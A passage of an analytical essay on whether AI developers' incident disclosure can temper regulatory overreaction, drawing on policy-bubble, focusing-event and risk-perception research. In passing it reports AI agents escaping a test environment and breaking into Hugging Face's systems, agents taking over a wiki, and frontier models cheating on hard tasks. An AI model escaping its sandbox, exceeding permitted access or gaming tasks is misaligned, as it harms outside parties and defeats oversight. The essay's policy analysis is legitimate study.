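# Can transparency by AI developers prevent overreaction in regulation after an incident?

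## The claim and how to test it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually know more about those systems' failures than anyone outside does. In debates over AI policy, transparency means that developers share some of this knowledge, including the dangers they found in testing, the safeguards they chose, and the times when a system did something it should not have done. Advocates say this helps customers make better choices and allows independent checks on safety. Governments also sometimes respond to a shocking accident with rules whose burdens outweigh the protection they provide, and some advocates think developers can make this less likely by being open beforehand.

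The claim assumes a sequence of events. Developers disclose risks and near misses before a serious accident happens. Officials and the public take notice and form a roughly accurate idea of how dangerous the technology is and in what ways. When an accident happens, it surprises them less, and the rules that follow fit the cause because legislators already know something about how these systems fail.

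The argument could fail at any step. People may ignore the disclosures, or read them and become more frightened. An accident that everyone foresaw can still kill people, and voters may be angrier if the company knew of the risk. Legislators who understand the cause may still prefer to regulate something else.

The claim is that governments respond more proportionately to an accident of a given size when developers were open than when they were not. A separate argument is that openness prevents accidents because firms learn from one another's mistakes. That may well be true, and it would reduce the number of overreactions by reducing the number of accidents.

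### Who makes the claim

The most explicit version of this claim for AI is in *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article in the online journal Just Security. The article, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that one large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and lead to restrictive rules that stifle it. Part of its proposed remedy is a central federal system for reporting AI incidents, which would give policymakers "the data to craft targeted safeguards" instead of blanket regulation.

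The precedent in that article is nuclear power. CNAS cites a statistical association between the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the figure measures construction rather than regulation, and utilities stop building reactors for many reasons. Even if the accident caused the whole decline, that would not show whether more openness beforehand would have softened it.

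*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a related but more cautious argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. It recommends that government collect reports of harm from AI systems, as it already does for vaccines and aircraft. According to the report, this would address "a core impediment to targeted AI regulation", which is that regulators don't know which harms are occurring. This supports the last step of the claim, that good information leads to well-fitted rules. But the report's argument doesn't depend on surprise and would hold just as well in a year without accidents, so the part of the claim about shock and expectations needs separate evidence.

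Developers also make this argument. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and fails to prevent harm. It put transparency first among three elements of a better approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that nobody in 2023 and 2024 could tell what form the risks would take, so laws written then would probably have missed them. He thought developers should instead disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and lawmakers could later use that evidence to target the worst risks precisely. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), on these grounds.

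Amodei goes on to say that the time for waiting has passed. He now wants compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In his version, openness makes strict regulation accurate when the time for it comes, rather than keeping regulation light.

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), combines transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period". Its stated purpose is to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. Writing restraint into the statute suggests some doubt about whether legislators would otherwise respond to openness with patience.

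Some of these people have a stake in the answer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that those with the most to lose from an AI slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation, and that critics feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the biggest firms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security staff that complicated rules would require. A developer that argues openness earns measured treatment would benefit from that bargain. The argument could still be correct, but the developer's interest in it is a reason to look for evidence outside the AI industry.

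Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts the value of broad disclosure mandates. Commenting on a proposed national AI incident database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he says of such mandates that "sometimes they can backfire", because they burden firms and produce information that nobody can use. If he is right, broad mandates would fail at the first step, which is giving people accurate expectations. Thierer would accept a narrower system for critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also expects reports to invite lawsuits, but Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit behind the proposal, thinks taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably.

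Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes SB 53 from the opposite direction. It contrasts the law with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections and verification, and concludes that disclosure is not enough for a technology the law treats as potentially catastrophic.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) and *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) both count near misses as incidents. It is better to separate them here, because developers can disclose near misses before an accident happens to which a government might overreact.

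In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was an incident, but if a safeguard had stopped the models at the edge of OpenAI's network, the escape would arguably have been a near miss, and the public might never have heard of it.

Both differ from a risk, which is a danger that a system poses whether or not anything has happened yet. Developers have more practice at publishing risks, in the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI conceded the gap in September 2026. It was "past time", the company wrote in a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* quotes, to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents, and "not just misalignment properties of our models". (Misalignment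 means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Public disclosure makes it available to everyone, while notification sends it to a regulator or an affected party, whether or not the public ever learns of it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that OpenAI did both after the Hugging Face break-in, publishing an account and informing the European AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission. Notification alone can prepare officials while protecting trade secrets and details that attackers could exploit. But it does not make an incident less surprising to the public, to whom legislators answer. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many cases for a different reason, which is that journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to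 spot a technology's harms.

Voluntary disclosure has a selection problem because companies decide which incidents to reveal. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) relays an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that companies feel more pressure to reveal incidents that hurt outsiders, while events inside their own systems can stay hidden. Those internal events include most of the near misses that the claim relies on. Companies do not always disclose incidents that affect outsiders either. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The acknowledgement came a day after independent researchers published their own account.

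Mandatory disclosure rules cover reluctant firms, but those firms may not comply. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, describe a more basic problem. The same system can rarely serve both learning from failures and accountability for them, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering information. A common compromise, which the Future Society proposes for AI, is to make reporting compulsory for grave events and voluntary for near misses. This is sensible safety policy, but it lets developers decide what to disclose before a disaster.

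One company's transparency may not help it much. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He contrasted AI with aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Calculating a similar rate for AI requires exposure data, a record of how much people use a system, as well as a count of incidents. AI developers publish little exposure data. On a 2024 transparency index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers averaged 15 percent on the downstream impact of their models, their lowest score in any area.

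### How to judge a response

A proportionate response is a policy whose costs fit its benefits and whose scope fits the cause of the harm. An overreaction imposes costs without benefits large enough to offset them. Sometimes an overreaction reinforces itself and lasts for years, which political scientists call a policy bubble. People often call a policy an overreaction long before anyone could have measured its costs and benefits. Three tests are useful, though each can mislead: whether the costs exceed the benefits, whether the policy reaches far beyond the cause of the harm, and whether the government later reversed it.

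Comparing a rule's costs and benefits comes closest to the definition of overreaction, but the benefits of a safety rule are accidents that did not happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of accident costs $20 billion and has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year. One rule costs $100 million a year and halves the chance to 1 percent, which saves an expected $200 million a year, twice its cost. Another rule costs the same but lowers the chance only to 1.9 percent, which saves an expected $20 million a year, a fifth of its cost. The probability of no accident in ten years is about 90 percent under the first rule and 83 percent under the second, so a decade without an accident would do little to show whether a rule was worth its cost.

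Even the 2 percent is a guess for an accident that has never happened. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) acknowledges that no statistics exist for the catastrophes AI researchers predict, but argues that a first disaster can still be predictable enough to act on. Compliance budgets are easy to add up, but the full cost of a rule is also uncertain because nobody can count the products it discouraged.

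Scope is easier to observe. If a single faulty component caused an accident and the legislature banned the whole class of machine, the ban is probably too broad. But a cause can be described more or less generally. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in might be a leaky test environment, in which case a proportionate rule would concern test environments. Or it might be that current models cheat when a task is hard. CNAS reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least one in six of the frontier models' successful completions of its hardest tasks. If that is the cause, a rule about test environments is too narrow, and a much broader one might be proportionate.

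Road safety went through a similar change. For decades, American policy treated crashes as failures of driving and road design. Lupo recounts that in the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people a year were dying in crashes, regulators accepted that some crashes would always happen and made manufacturers protect the people inside the car. This was about the right response to the pattern of crashes, though it went far beyond the cause of any single one.

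Reversing a rule is sometimes an admission of error. Thierer, in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, attributes the rework of that state's law to a rushed attempt that left lawmakers fixing their own mistakes. But a legislature may also retreat because the affected companies lobbied well, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A rule's survival doesn't prove much either, since a bad rule can last because somebody profits from it. Good rules can also be unpopular for years. American carmakers opposed compulsory seat belts before the federal mandate of 1968, and in a 1984 poll 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The federal road safety agency now estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. If Congress had reversed the mandate in the 1970s, the reversal test would have wrongly classified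 it as an overreaction.

The tests fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. We can be fairly confident that a policy was an overreaction if it was expensive, it covered systems unrelated to the accident, and legislators dropped it after a review found no benefit, but most real cases are less clear.

The opposite error, underreaction, is at least as easy to find. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. The government prosecuted the student but did not address the structural weaknesses the worm had exposed. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a missed chance and say the United States still suffers the effects. They describe a similar failure with tobacco. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each packet, after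 companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Both responses were poor policy, though neither would look excessive by any of the three tests.

If openness works by making accidents less surprising, it could also lead to underreaction. After many disclosed near misses, officials may treat a grave incident as no more serious than those and do nothing. An observer who looked only for harsh rules would count that as a success. A mild response in a country with open developers is therefore evidence for the claim only if a mild response was appropriate, and a strict response is evidence against it only if the rules added too little safety to justify their burdens.

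## Why governments overreact after disasters

After a disaster, a government has to decide how much the event reveals about the danger, usually while voters are frightened and investigators are still at work. The political scientist Moshe Maor started from that decision in *Policy Overreaction* (2012). He sorted overreactions into four modes, based on whether the event behind them was good or bad news and whether policymakers overestimated what it meant or judged it accurately.

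If a delivery drone crashes and kills someone, ministers might overreact by grounding every drone. They might do so because they overestimate the risk, concluding from one crash that every drone is likely to fail. Or they might know the crash was a fluke but act because voters expect something dramatic. Governments can overreact to good news for similar reasons. If a trial of medical drones goes well in one town, ministers might pay for a national network because they mistake a lucky result for proof that the drones work, or because the trial is popular and they want to be associated with it.

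Better information would help the ministers who misjudged the crash or the trial, but would do little to stop those who understood the event and overreacted anyway.

### Neglect, then a rush

The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explain sudden, drastic policies differently in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They argue that governments do too little for long periods and then a great deal at once, because a legislature can think seriously about only a few subjects at a time. Any other problem may grow for years while the policy stays the same, until something forces legislators to look at it and they try to catch up all at once. In American budgets, they found that most yearly changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with fewer moderate ones than there would be if governments adjusted steadily. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

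Baumgartner (2015), in *Policy Competition and Friction*, lists reasons the quiet periods last so long. The people who wrote a policy are often still in office, and changing it can mean admitting that it was inadequate. Opponents can always say that a replacement is untested. But he thinks the biggest obstacle is probably that officials have more important things to deal with. In a study of lobbying, he and his colleagues found that about a fifth of the campaigns made no progress even though nobody opposed them. As a result, a small correction that affects a few people can be harder to pass than a law that affects millions.

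A sudden law is therefore not necessarily excessive. Suppose a growing hazard requires one new safety rule a year. A legislature that passes no rules for nine years and ten in the tenth will look panicked, and companies will complain about the burden. It will have acted too late, but it will have ended up with the right number of rules.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines what ends the quiet periods. Birkland describes a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In ordinary times, the companies and officials who run an industry know more about its problems than their critics do and can play them down. After an oil spill, everyone sees the same pictures, and groups that have campaigned for years get an audience.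 Those groups often have a proposal ready, so the law that follows may reflect that proposal more than the accident.

A disaster may change little if no organised group is pushing for change. Birkland found that Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, because scientists and engineers were pressing for better preparation against earthquakes. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

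The public mood also affects how governments respond. Jennings, Farrall and colleagues, who studied how crime rose up the British policy agenda between 1960 and 2010, argue that an event can help overturn a settled policy when it seems to reflect a wider anxiety. By that reasoning, the same accident could lead to a strict law in one decade and to nothing in another.

Some large changes in law happen without a disaster. No-fault divorce was almost unknown in the United States in 1960 and nearly universal by 1980. Baumgartner attributes this to a slow change of opinion among professionals, with no major electoral fight.

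### How a fear spreads

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind, so they think the danger is more likely and talk about it more. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. They use it to explain public alarm and describe two ways it grows.

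One way alarm spreads is through people treating each other's worry as information. Someone who knows nothing about a chemical hears that her neighbours are worried and reasonably takes this as evidence of danger. When she repeats the worry, the next person counts it as further evidence, though she has added no knowledge of her own. Twenty people may end up alarmed because of one person's evidence.

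Concern for reputation also contributes to overreaction. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet because their friends would think them callous, and their silence makes the alarm look unanimous. Politicians feel this pressure more than most people, since an opponent can easily attack a vote against a safety bill after someone has died.

Kuran and Sunstein give the example of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it could cause cancer in children. Apple sales fell, some schools stopped serving apples, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence. But it was partly right, since the Environmental Protection Agency also considered Alar a probable carcinogen and disagreed with the campaigners mainly about the size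 of the risk.

Maor (2020), in *A social network perspective on the interaction between policy bubbles*, cites newer evidence that each additional moral and emotional word increased a message's spread by about 20 percent in online debates about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Maor also warns that a correction may spread less than the false story it corrects, so the story can go on affecting policy long after someone has disproved it.

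### Policy bubbles

Most scares pass, but the policy that a scare produces sometimes keeps expanding for years. Two 2014 articles, both titled *Policy Bubbles*, tried to explain why. Jones, with Herschel Thomas and Michelle Wolfe, described a bubble as sustained overinvestment, in which a government puts more into a policy instrument than the instrument is worth as a means to its goal. Maor's *Policy Bubbles* (2014) starts instead from overreaction, real or perceived, and explains its persistence by positive feedback, in which each expansion of the policy makes the next one more likely.

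People tend to want less additional spending on something once the government has started to spend more on it, though, so many political scientists compare the public to a thermostat. Maor accepts that this is true on average but thinks the comparison misses the extreme cases.

In his account, a bubble forms when people who see an opportunity in a policy build enthusiasm for it, or when the policy happens to suit the public mood. It grows as others join in because the policy looks popular or successful. Journalists report the good news, and a reputation earned years earlier may outlast the results. Eventually, expanding the policy further brings smaller benefits, people notice, and support falls, gradually or all at once.

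The pressure behind a single overreaction weakens as people forget the event that caused it, but a policy bubble can last after that because the policy has gained supporters of its own.

Maor thinks some bubbles are beneficial. One he describes this way is the British railway mania of the 1840s, which left the country with a much larger railway system. His example of a harmful bubble is China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961, which ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

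The two 2014 definitions lead to different measurements. Jones, Thomas and Wolfe would evaluate what a policy instrument achieves, leaving out its symbolic value. To test whether prisons are a bubble, a researcher would estimate how much crime another prison place prevents and compare that with its cost. Maor proposes tracking a policy's budget over 50 years or more alongside the severity of the problem, media coverage, public opinion and concern in parliament. Spending that rises with public demand while the problem shrinks would suggest a bubble. He also proposes surveying experts and officials and analysing how emotion spreads on social networks.

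Maor's measure requires less knowledge of cause and effect, but it can more easily count a successful policy as an overreaction. If a city hires more firefighters and then has fewer fires, the new firefighters may be the reason. Neither method had produced much by 2020, when Maor wrote that no empirical study had yet systematically identified a policy bubble or found a reliable way to measure one.

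Maor's recent work is mainly about why policy bubbles last. *Towards a theory of policy bubbles* (2025) describes a "lock-in stage", a long conflict between people who promote an accurate picture of the policy and people who promote a distorted one. In democracies, supporters protect the policy through four kinds of capture: constitutional, technological, cultural and informational. For instance, a constitutional amendment is hard to repeal, and selective statistics can hide a policy's failure. These defences stop later officials, new legislative majorities and oversight bodies from scaling the policy back. The essays collected in *Policy Bubbles* (Maor, 2026) follow several cases, including the expansion of NATO, from emergence through maturation to "termination or incorporation".

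An economic bubble bursts when buyers stop paying the price, but laws have no market price. Baumgartner doubts that political imbalances must correct themselves. He points out that airlines, unlike their passengers, are organised, and that this imbalance is not temporary.

Governments that suspect a policy bubble have three options, according to Maor's *How can governments respond to policy bubbles driven by dysfunctional emotions?* (2025). They can wait, which makes sense early on, when nobody can be confident that a bubble exists. They can try to calm the emotions behind it if cutting the policy is politically impossible. Or they can prick it deliberately if its growth is doing serious harm that they could not otherwise control.

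### Overreacting on purpose

In these accounts, leaders mostly overreact because they are mistaken, distracted or swept along. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that some leaders overreact knowingly, usually when they are vulnerable at the next election. They may do more than the problem requires because voters want it, or take an extreme position to stand out. They do this on subjects where it is easy to claim credit.

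Leaders may also do too little on purpose, to avoid blame, and then do too much later. This seems especially likely when warnings preceded the accident, since a minister who ignored them has the most to make up for.

Maor argues in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018) that such a response can succeed. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, central banks followed the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot's advice to lend freely, at a high rate and on good collateral. Within a month of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, Congress authorised $700 billion to address the banking crisis, and it cut the sum to $475 billion once the banks were stable. In 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The ECB never had to use the bond-buying programme it then announced, so the promise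 cost very little money.

It is hard to see why these should count as overreactions. If the lending prevented a collapse of the banking system, its benefits probably exceeded its costs, so it would not meet Maor's 2012 definition. He now also applies the term to policies that leaders themselves consider disproportionate or present as disproportionate. This broader definition is useful for studying how leaders behave, but it groups frightening promises that work with wasteful laws, which are very different.

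Maor sets a high standard for proving that an overreaction was deliberate. Researchers should show that policymakers thought the option disproportionate, designed it to be so, and debated it carefully, preferably with testimony from people who were present. Few politicians will admit to passing a safety law they thought excessive, so deliberate overreaction is probably more common than researchers can document, though how much more is unknown.

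### American crime policy

Jones, Thomas and Wolfe treat American crime policy as a likely bubble, as does Maor. The problem was real at first, as the rate of violent crime recorded by American police more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1991. Imprisonment had been steady for half a century, at roughly 110 people per 100,000 according to The American Conservative, before it began to climb in the 1970s. Incarceration was roughly five times as high in 2008 as in 1975, according to Neal and Rick (2023) in *The Role of Policy in Prison Growth and Decline*. The early part of this rise could be the kind of late correction that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

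The violent crime rate fell by nearly half between 1991 and 2010, but imprisonment kept rising for most of that time. *Policy Bubbles* (Sharma, 2025), a summary of a lecture by Maor, says the bubble began in 1991 and ended in 2010.

California's "three strikes" law shows how a focusing event can change policy. After his daughter was murdered in 1992, Mike Reynolds campaigned for a bill that would impose much longer sentences on repeat offenders, but a state assembly committee rejected it in 1993. That October, a man with a long criminal record kidnapped and murdered a twelve-year-old girl, Polly Klaas. The legislature passed the bill the following March, and voters approved a nearly identical measure in November. Although the murder had drawn attention to violent reoffenders, the law imposed at least 25 years to life for any third felony after two serious or violent ones, even if the third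 was a minor theft.

Other incentives soon helped sustain the policy. In 1994 Congress offered states extra money for prisons if they made violent offenders serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. New prisons brought jobs to nearby towns, and politicians of both parties competed to look tough on crime. Maor argues that media coverage of immigration worsened a culture of fear, which connected the crime bubble with record deportations and with low investment in schools in states with fast-growing Latino populations.

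The reversal began in Texas, where legislators facing a large bill for new prisons chose in 2007 to pay for treatment and supervision instead. Other states followed. David Dagan and Steven Teles, in *Prison Break* (2016), attribute much of the change to conservative activists who persuaded politicians on their own side. Republicans found it easier to accept that prisons were a wasteful government programme when they heard it from a trusted ally rather than a criminologist. In 2012 Californians narrowed the three-strikes law so that, in most cases, the third crime also had to be serious or violent. But the bubble, if it was one, has only partly deflated, as the American imprisonment rate is still more than three times what it was in the early 1970s.

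Whether it was a bubble depends on what the prisons achieved. Crime may have fallen partly because so many offenders were in prison, in which case rising spending and falling crime would be consistent with a successful policy. In 2004, the economist Steven Levitt attributed about a third of the fall in crime during the 1990s to imprisonment. *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It* (Doleac 2024) cites estimates that crime costs the United States $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year, so a policy that cut those costs by even 1 percent would be worth at least $50 billion annually.

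*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017), a review of about three dozen studies, provides the best evidence on the other side. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight of the studies, found significant problems in seven, and substantially reinterpreted four. He concluded that, at the levels of imprisonment then typical in the United States, locking up fewer people would have no net effect on crime outside prison, though he describes the estimate as uncertain. Prison stops people from offending outside while they are held, but it tends to make them more likely to offend after release.

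Levitt and Roodman could both be right. The first prison places added may have held very dangerous people, and the last ones mostly people who were not. If so, the later growth of American prisons was an overreaction even if the earlier growth was not. However, Neal and Rick note that the available data do not allow precise estimates of what drove the boom. Even with decades of crime statistics and thousands of researchers, this is about as firm a conclusion as anyone can reach.

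### Is it really overreaction?

Some apparent overreactions look more reasonable once we account for political constraints. Legislators have limited time, and a narrow, well-designed law may take years to negotiate, leaving less time for other work. A blunt law that can pass this month might be the best one available. On this view, most policy is proportionate, and researchers who call it excessive are comparing it with an ideal law that no legislature could have passed.

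Fear is itself a harm, so a rule that relieves it has a benefit even if it prevents few accidents. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents only $20 million in expected damage. If 50 million people would each pay $2 a year for the reassurance, the rule's benefits rise to $120 million and exceed its cost. But a company's openness might provide the same reassurance for much less, in which case the rule would be poor value.

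But this argument can be taken so far that it excuses any policy. Losing votes harms a minister, but saving the minister's seat is not worth billions to the society that spends them. Maor says in *Policy Over- and Underreaction*, a 2025 collection of essays, that proportionate policy should not always be the ultimate aim from a political executive's point of view. That may explain why the executive chose a policy, but everyone else can still judge it by what it does for them.

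Overreaction is also hard to identify because people disagree about what a policy is for. Baumgartner asks whether the lack of gun control in the United States is a bubble or a stable equilibrium, and answers that "it depends on how we look at the issue". Someone who values the right to bear arms and someone who wants fewer shootings can agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether the government has done too little. Similarly, critics and defenders of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals in 2002, differ partly over how much investors' trust is worth. Maor's definition makes such disagreements harder to settle because it counts perceived as well as objective costs and benefits. A policy could then become an overreaction, or stop being one, only because opinion had changed.

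Despite these objections, people with very different values can agree that a government paid too much if it could have reached the same public goal at half the price.

### What better information could change

Disclosure is most likely to help when people overestimate a danger because they lack facts. If officials already know how often a type of failure happens, they can judge the risk by more than the latest accident. An informational cascade is also weaker when people can check a claim against evidence other than their neighbours' alarm. Kuran and Sunstein recommended that governments make reliable information about risks easier to find.

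Lack of information only partly explains why governments neglect hazards for so long. Sometimes a company has hidden the hazard, and disclosure would fix that. But in many of Baumgartner's cases, the information was available and officials were busy with other things. Even if an AI developer published a near miss, legislators might not have time to read about it.

Disclosure would do much less about the other causes. People who keep quiet for fear of looking callous may already know the facts, and so may campaigners who use an accident to revive an old bill. Towns that depend on a prison for jobs will defend it whatever the research finds. Leaders who overreact on purpose already know that the danger is small, although better-informed voters might reward them less for overreacting. That would discourage leaders who follow public opinion more than it would discourage those who want to look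 resolute.

Even where ignorance is the problem, publishing the facts may not be enough. The FBI released national crime data every year while American prisons were filling up, and the figures showed that crime was falling. Yet in most years that Gallup asked during the 1990s and 2000s, more Americans said crime was rising than falling.

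## How disclosure could calm or inflame a response

After an accident, people form an opinion of the technology and of the company that ran it. Earlier disclosures can affect both opinions, and not always in the same direction. A published record might show that failures of this kind are rare and that engineers understand them, but also that the company knew about the danger and carried on.

### Signal value

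The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people's reaction to an accident depends partly on its signal value, which is how much it changes their estimate of the whole technology's danger. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues use his contrast between trains and reactors in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. People may conclude from a small accident at a nuclear reactor that nobody really understands reactors and that something worse is coming.

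A reaction that looks out of proportion to the harm can be reasonable when the technology is unfamiliar. Someone who has lived with trains all her life learns almost nothing from one more wreck, but the first reactor accident she hears about may be most of what she knows about reactors.

Disclosure could make AI more like trains in this respect. If developers had published their systems' failures for years, another similar failure would add little to what people knew. But a long record of chatbots giving bad medical advice would not prepare anyone for an AI agent that shut down a hospital.

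### A worked example

Suppose a regulator estimates how dangerous a system is by dividing its past accidents by its hours of use. The table shows this estimate, in accidents per million hours, for three records, before and after a further million hours with one accident.

| Record | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 10 million hours | 0.10 | 2/11, or 0.18 |
| 10 accidents in 100 million hours | 0.10 | 11/101, or 0.11 |
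| 30 accidents in 100 million hours | 0.30 | 31/101, or 0.31 |

The first two records look equally safe before the accident, which raises the estimate by 82 percent for the short record but by only 9 percent for the long one. If the regulator imposes strict rules whenever the estimate goes above 0.15, only the developer with the short record will face them after a single accident. If the true rate is 0.10 in both cases, that developer will face strict rules because of bad luck.

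The third developer's estimate hardly moves either, but it was above 0.15 to begin with. Disclosure makes the swing after an accident smaller, but it does not necessarily lower the level of regulation. This developer would face strict rules both before and after the accident, and those rules might well be proportionate. It would have done better, at least for a while, by showing the regulator only 10 million hours in which it happened to have one accident. A dangerous developer therefore has more reason than a safe one to avoid disclosure.

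A long record also helps only if the regulator believes it. Suppose the second developer falsified most of its record, and the regulator can confirm only 10 million hours and one accident. The estimate after the new accident would be 0.18 instead of 0.11, and a regulator who wonders what else the company has hidden might set it even higher.

Without exposure data, the second developer's ten accidents would simply look worse than the first developer's one.

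The example treats all accidents as equally bad and assumes that the danger per hour stays constant, although a new AI model may behave very differently from the one before it. It also puts the risk of any disaster that has never happened at zero, which no sensible regulator would believe. Near misses would be better evidence of the risk of such disasters.

Above all, it assumes that the regulator acts on the estimate. An official who deliberately overreacts may ban the system even knowing that the figure is 0.11.

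### Removing the need for a law

Sharing near misses could also prevent some accidents, even if developers share them only with one another. But the accidents that still happen will more often be ones nobody foresaw, and those have the highest signal value. If the industry learns well from its near misses, accidents might become rarer but more shocking.

Companies may also be able to prevent a law by improving their behaviour first. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that organising and lobbying are costly for consumers. A company can exploit this by restraining itself just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the trouble.

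For example, suppose a safety law would be worth $15 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $10 million. The campaign would leave the public $5 million better off. Now suppose the companies voluntarily make improvements worth $6 million. The law would add only another $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets less safety than the law would have provided, but it ends up $6 million better off instead of $5 million, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

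An accident could quickly undo this arrangement. Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that campaigning becomes cheaper when journalists are already interested. If the campaign's cost fell from $10 million to $5 million, the law would be worth pursuing again, even with the voluntary improvements in place and no change in anyone's view of the danger.

In this argument, the improvements themselves satisfy the public, and disclosure lets people check that the companies made them. A company that published its failures without fixing any of them would strengthen the case for a law.

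Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This is good evidence that firms respond to the threat, but weaker evidence that their restraint prevents regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that tested the effect of restraint directly on voters, activists and officials.

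### Trust is easier to lose

A published near miss provides the information about the technology that these arguments rely on, but it is also bad news about the company. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked students how various pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it, which he called the asymmetry principle. One reason he gave is that bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often a year in which nothing went wrong.

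The only good news that had a large effect was the creation of a local advisory board with legal authority to shut the plant down. The students seem to have cared more about giving outsiders power over the plant than about anything its managers could tell them.

This is discouraging for developers. Each near miss a developer publishes is bad news, which may outweigh the good news that the developer is honest. A developer that published ten near misses in a year could end up less trusted than a competitor that had just as many and published none.

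Later studies support the asymmetry but suggest that it has limits. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. People's existing beliefs may partly explain this, since someone who dislikes modified food can take bad news as confirmation and dismiss good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's existing trust in an industry tended to persist when they heard something new about it.

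If trust persists, the timing of disclosure matters. A company that people already trust can admit a failure with fairly little damage to its reputation, while a distrusted company may get no credit for doing so. The same admission will also seem worse during a scandal than in a quiet year, so companies still have reason to disclose problems beforehand, although this most helps those that are already trusted and need it least.

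*A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) reports that more than 50 years of research suggests we trust people who seem knowledgeable and similar to ourselves, as well as honest. It gives the example of doctors, whom patients see as competent, truthful and sharing their concerns. A developer that reports that its agents escaped from a test may seem more honest but less competent, and whether trust rises or falls depends on which impression is stronger. A clear account of what the company has since fixed probably helps it seem both honest and competent.

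### How publicity amplifies a risk

Most people will hear about a developer's incident report from a journalist, a campaigner or a friend instead of reading it themselves, and each of these sources decides what to pass on. Kasperson and colleagues call such people and institutions "amplification stations" because, like a stereo receiver, they can make a signal louder or quieter before it reaches the public.

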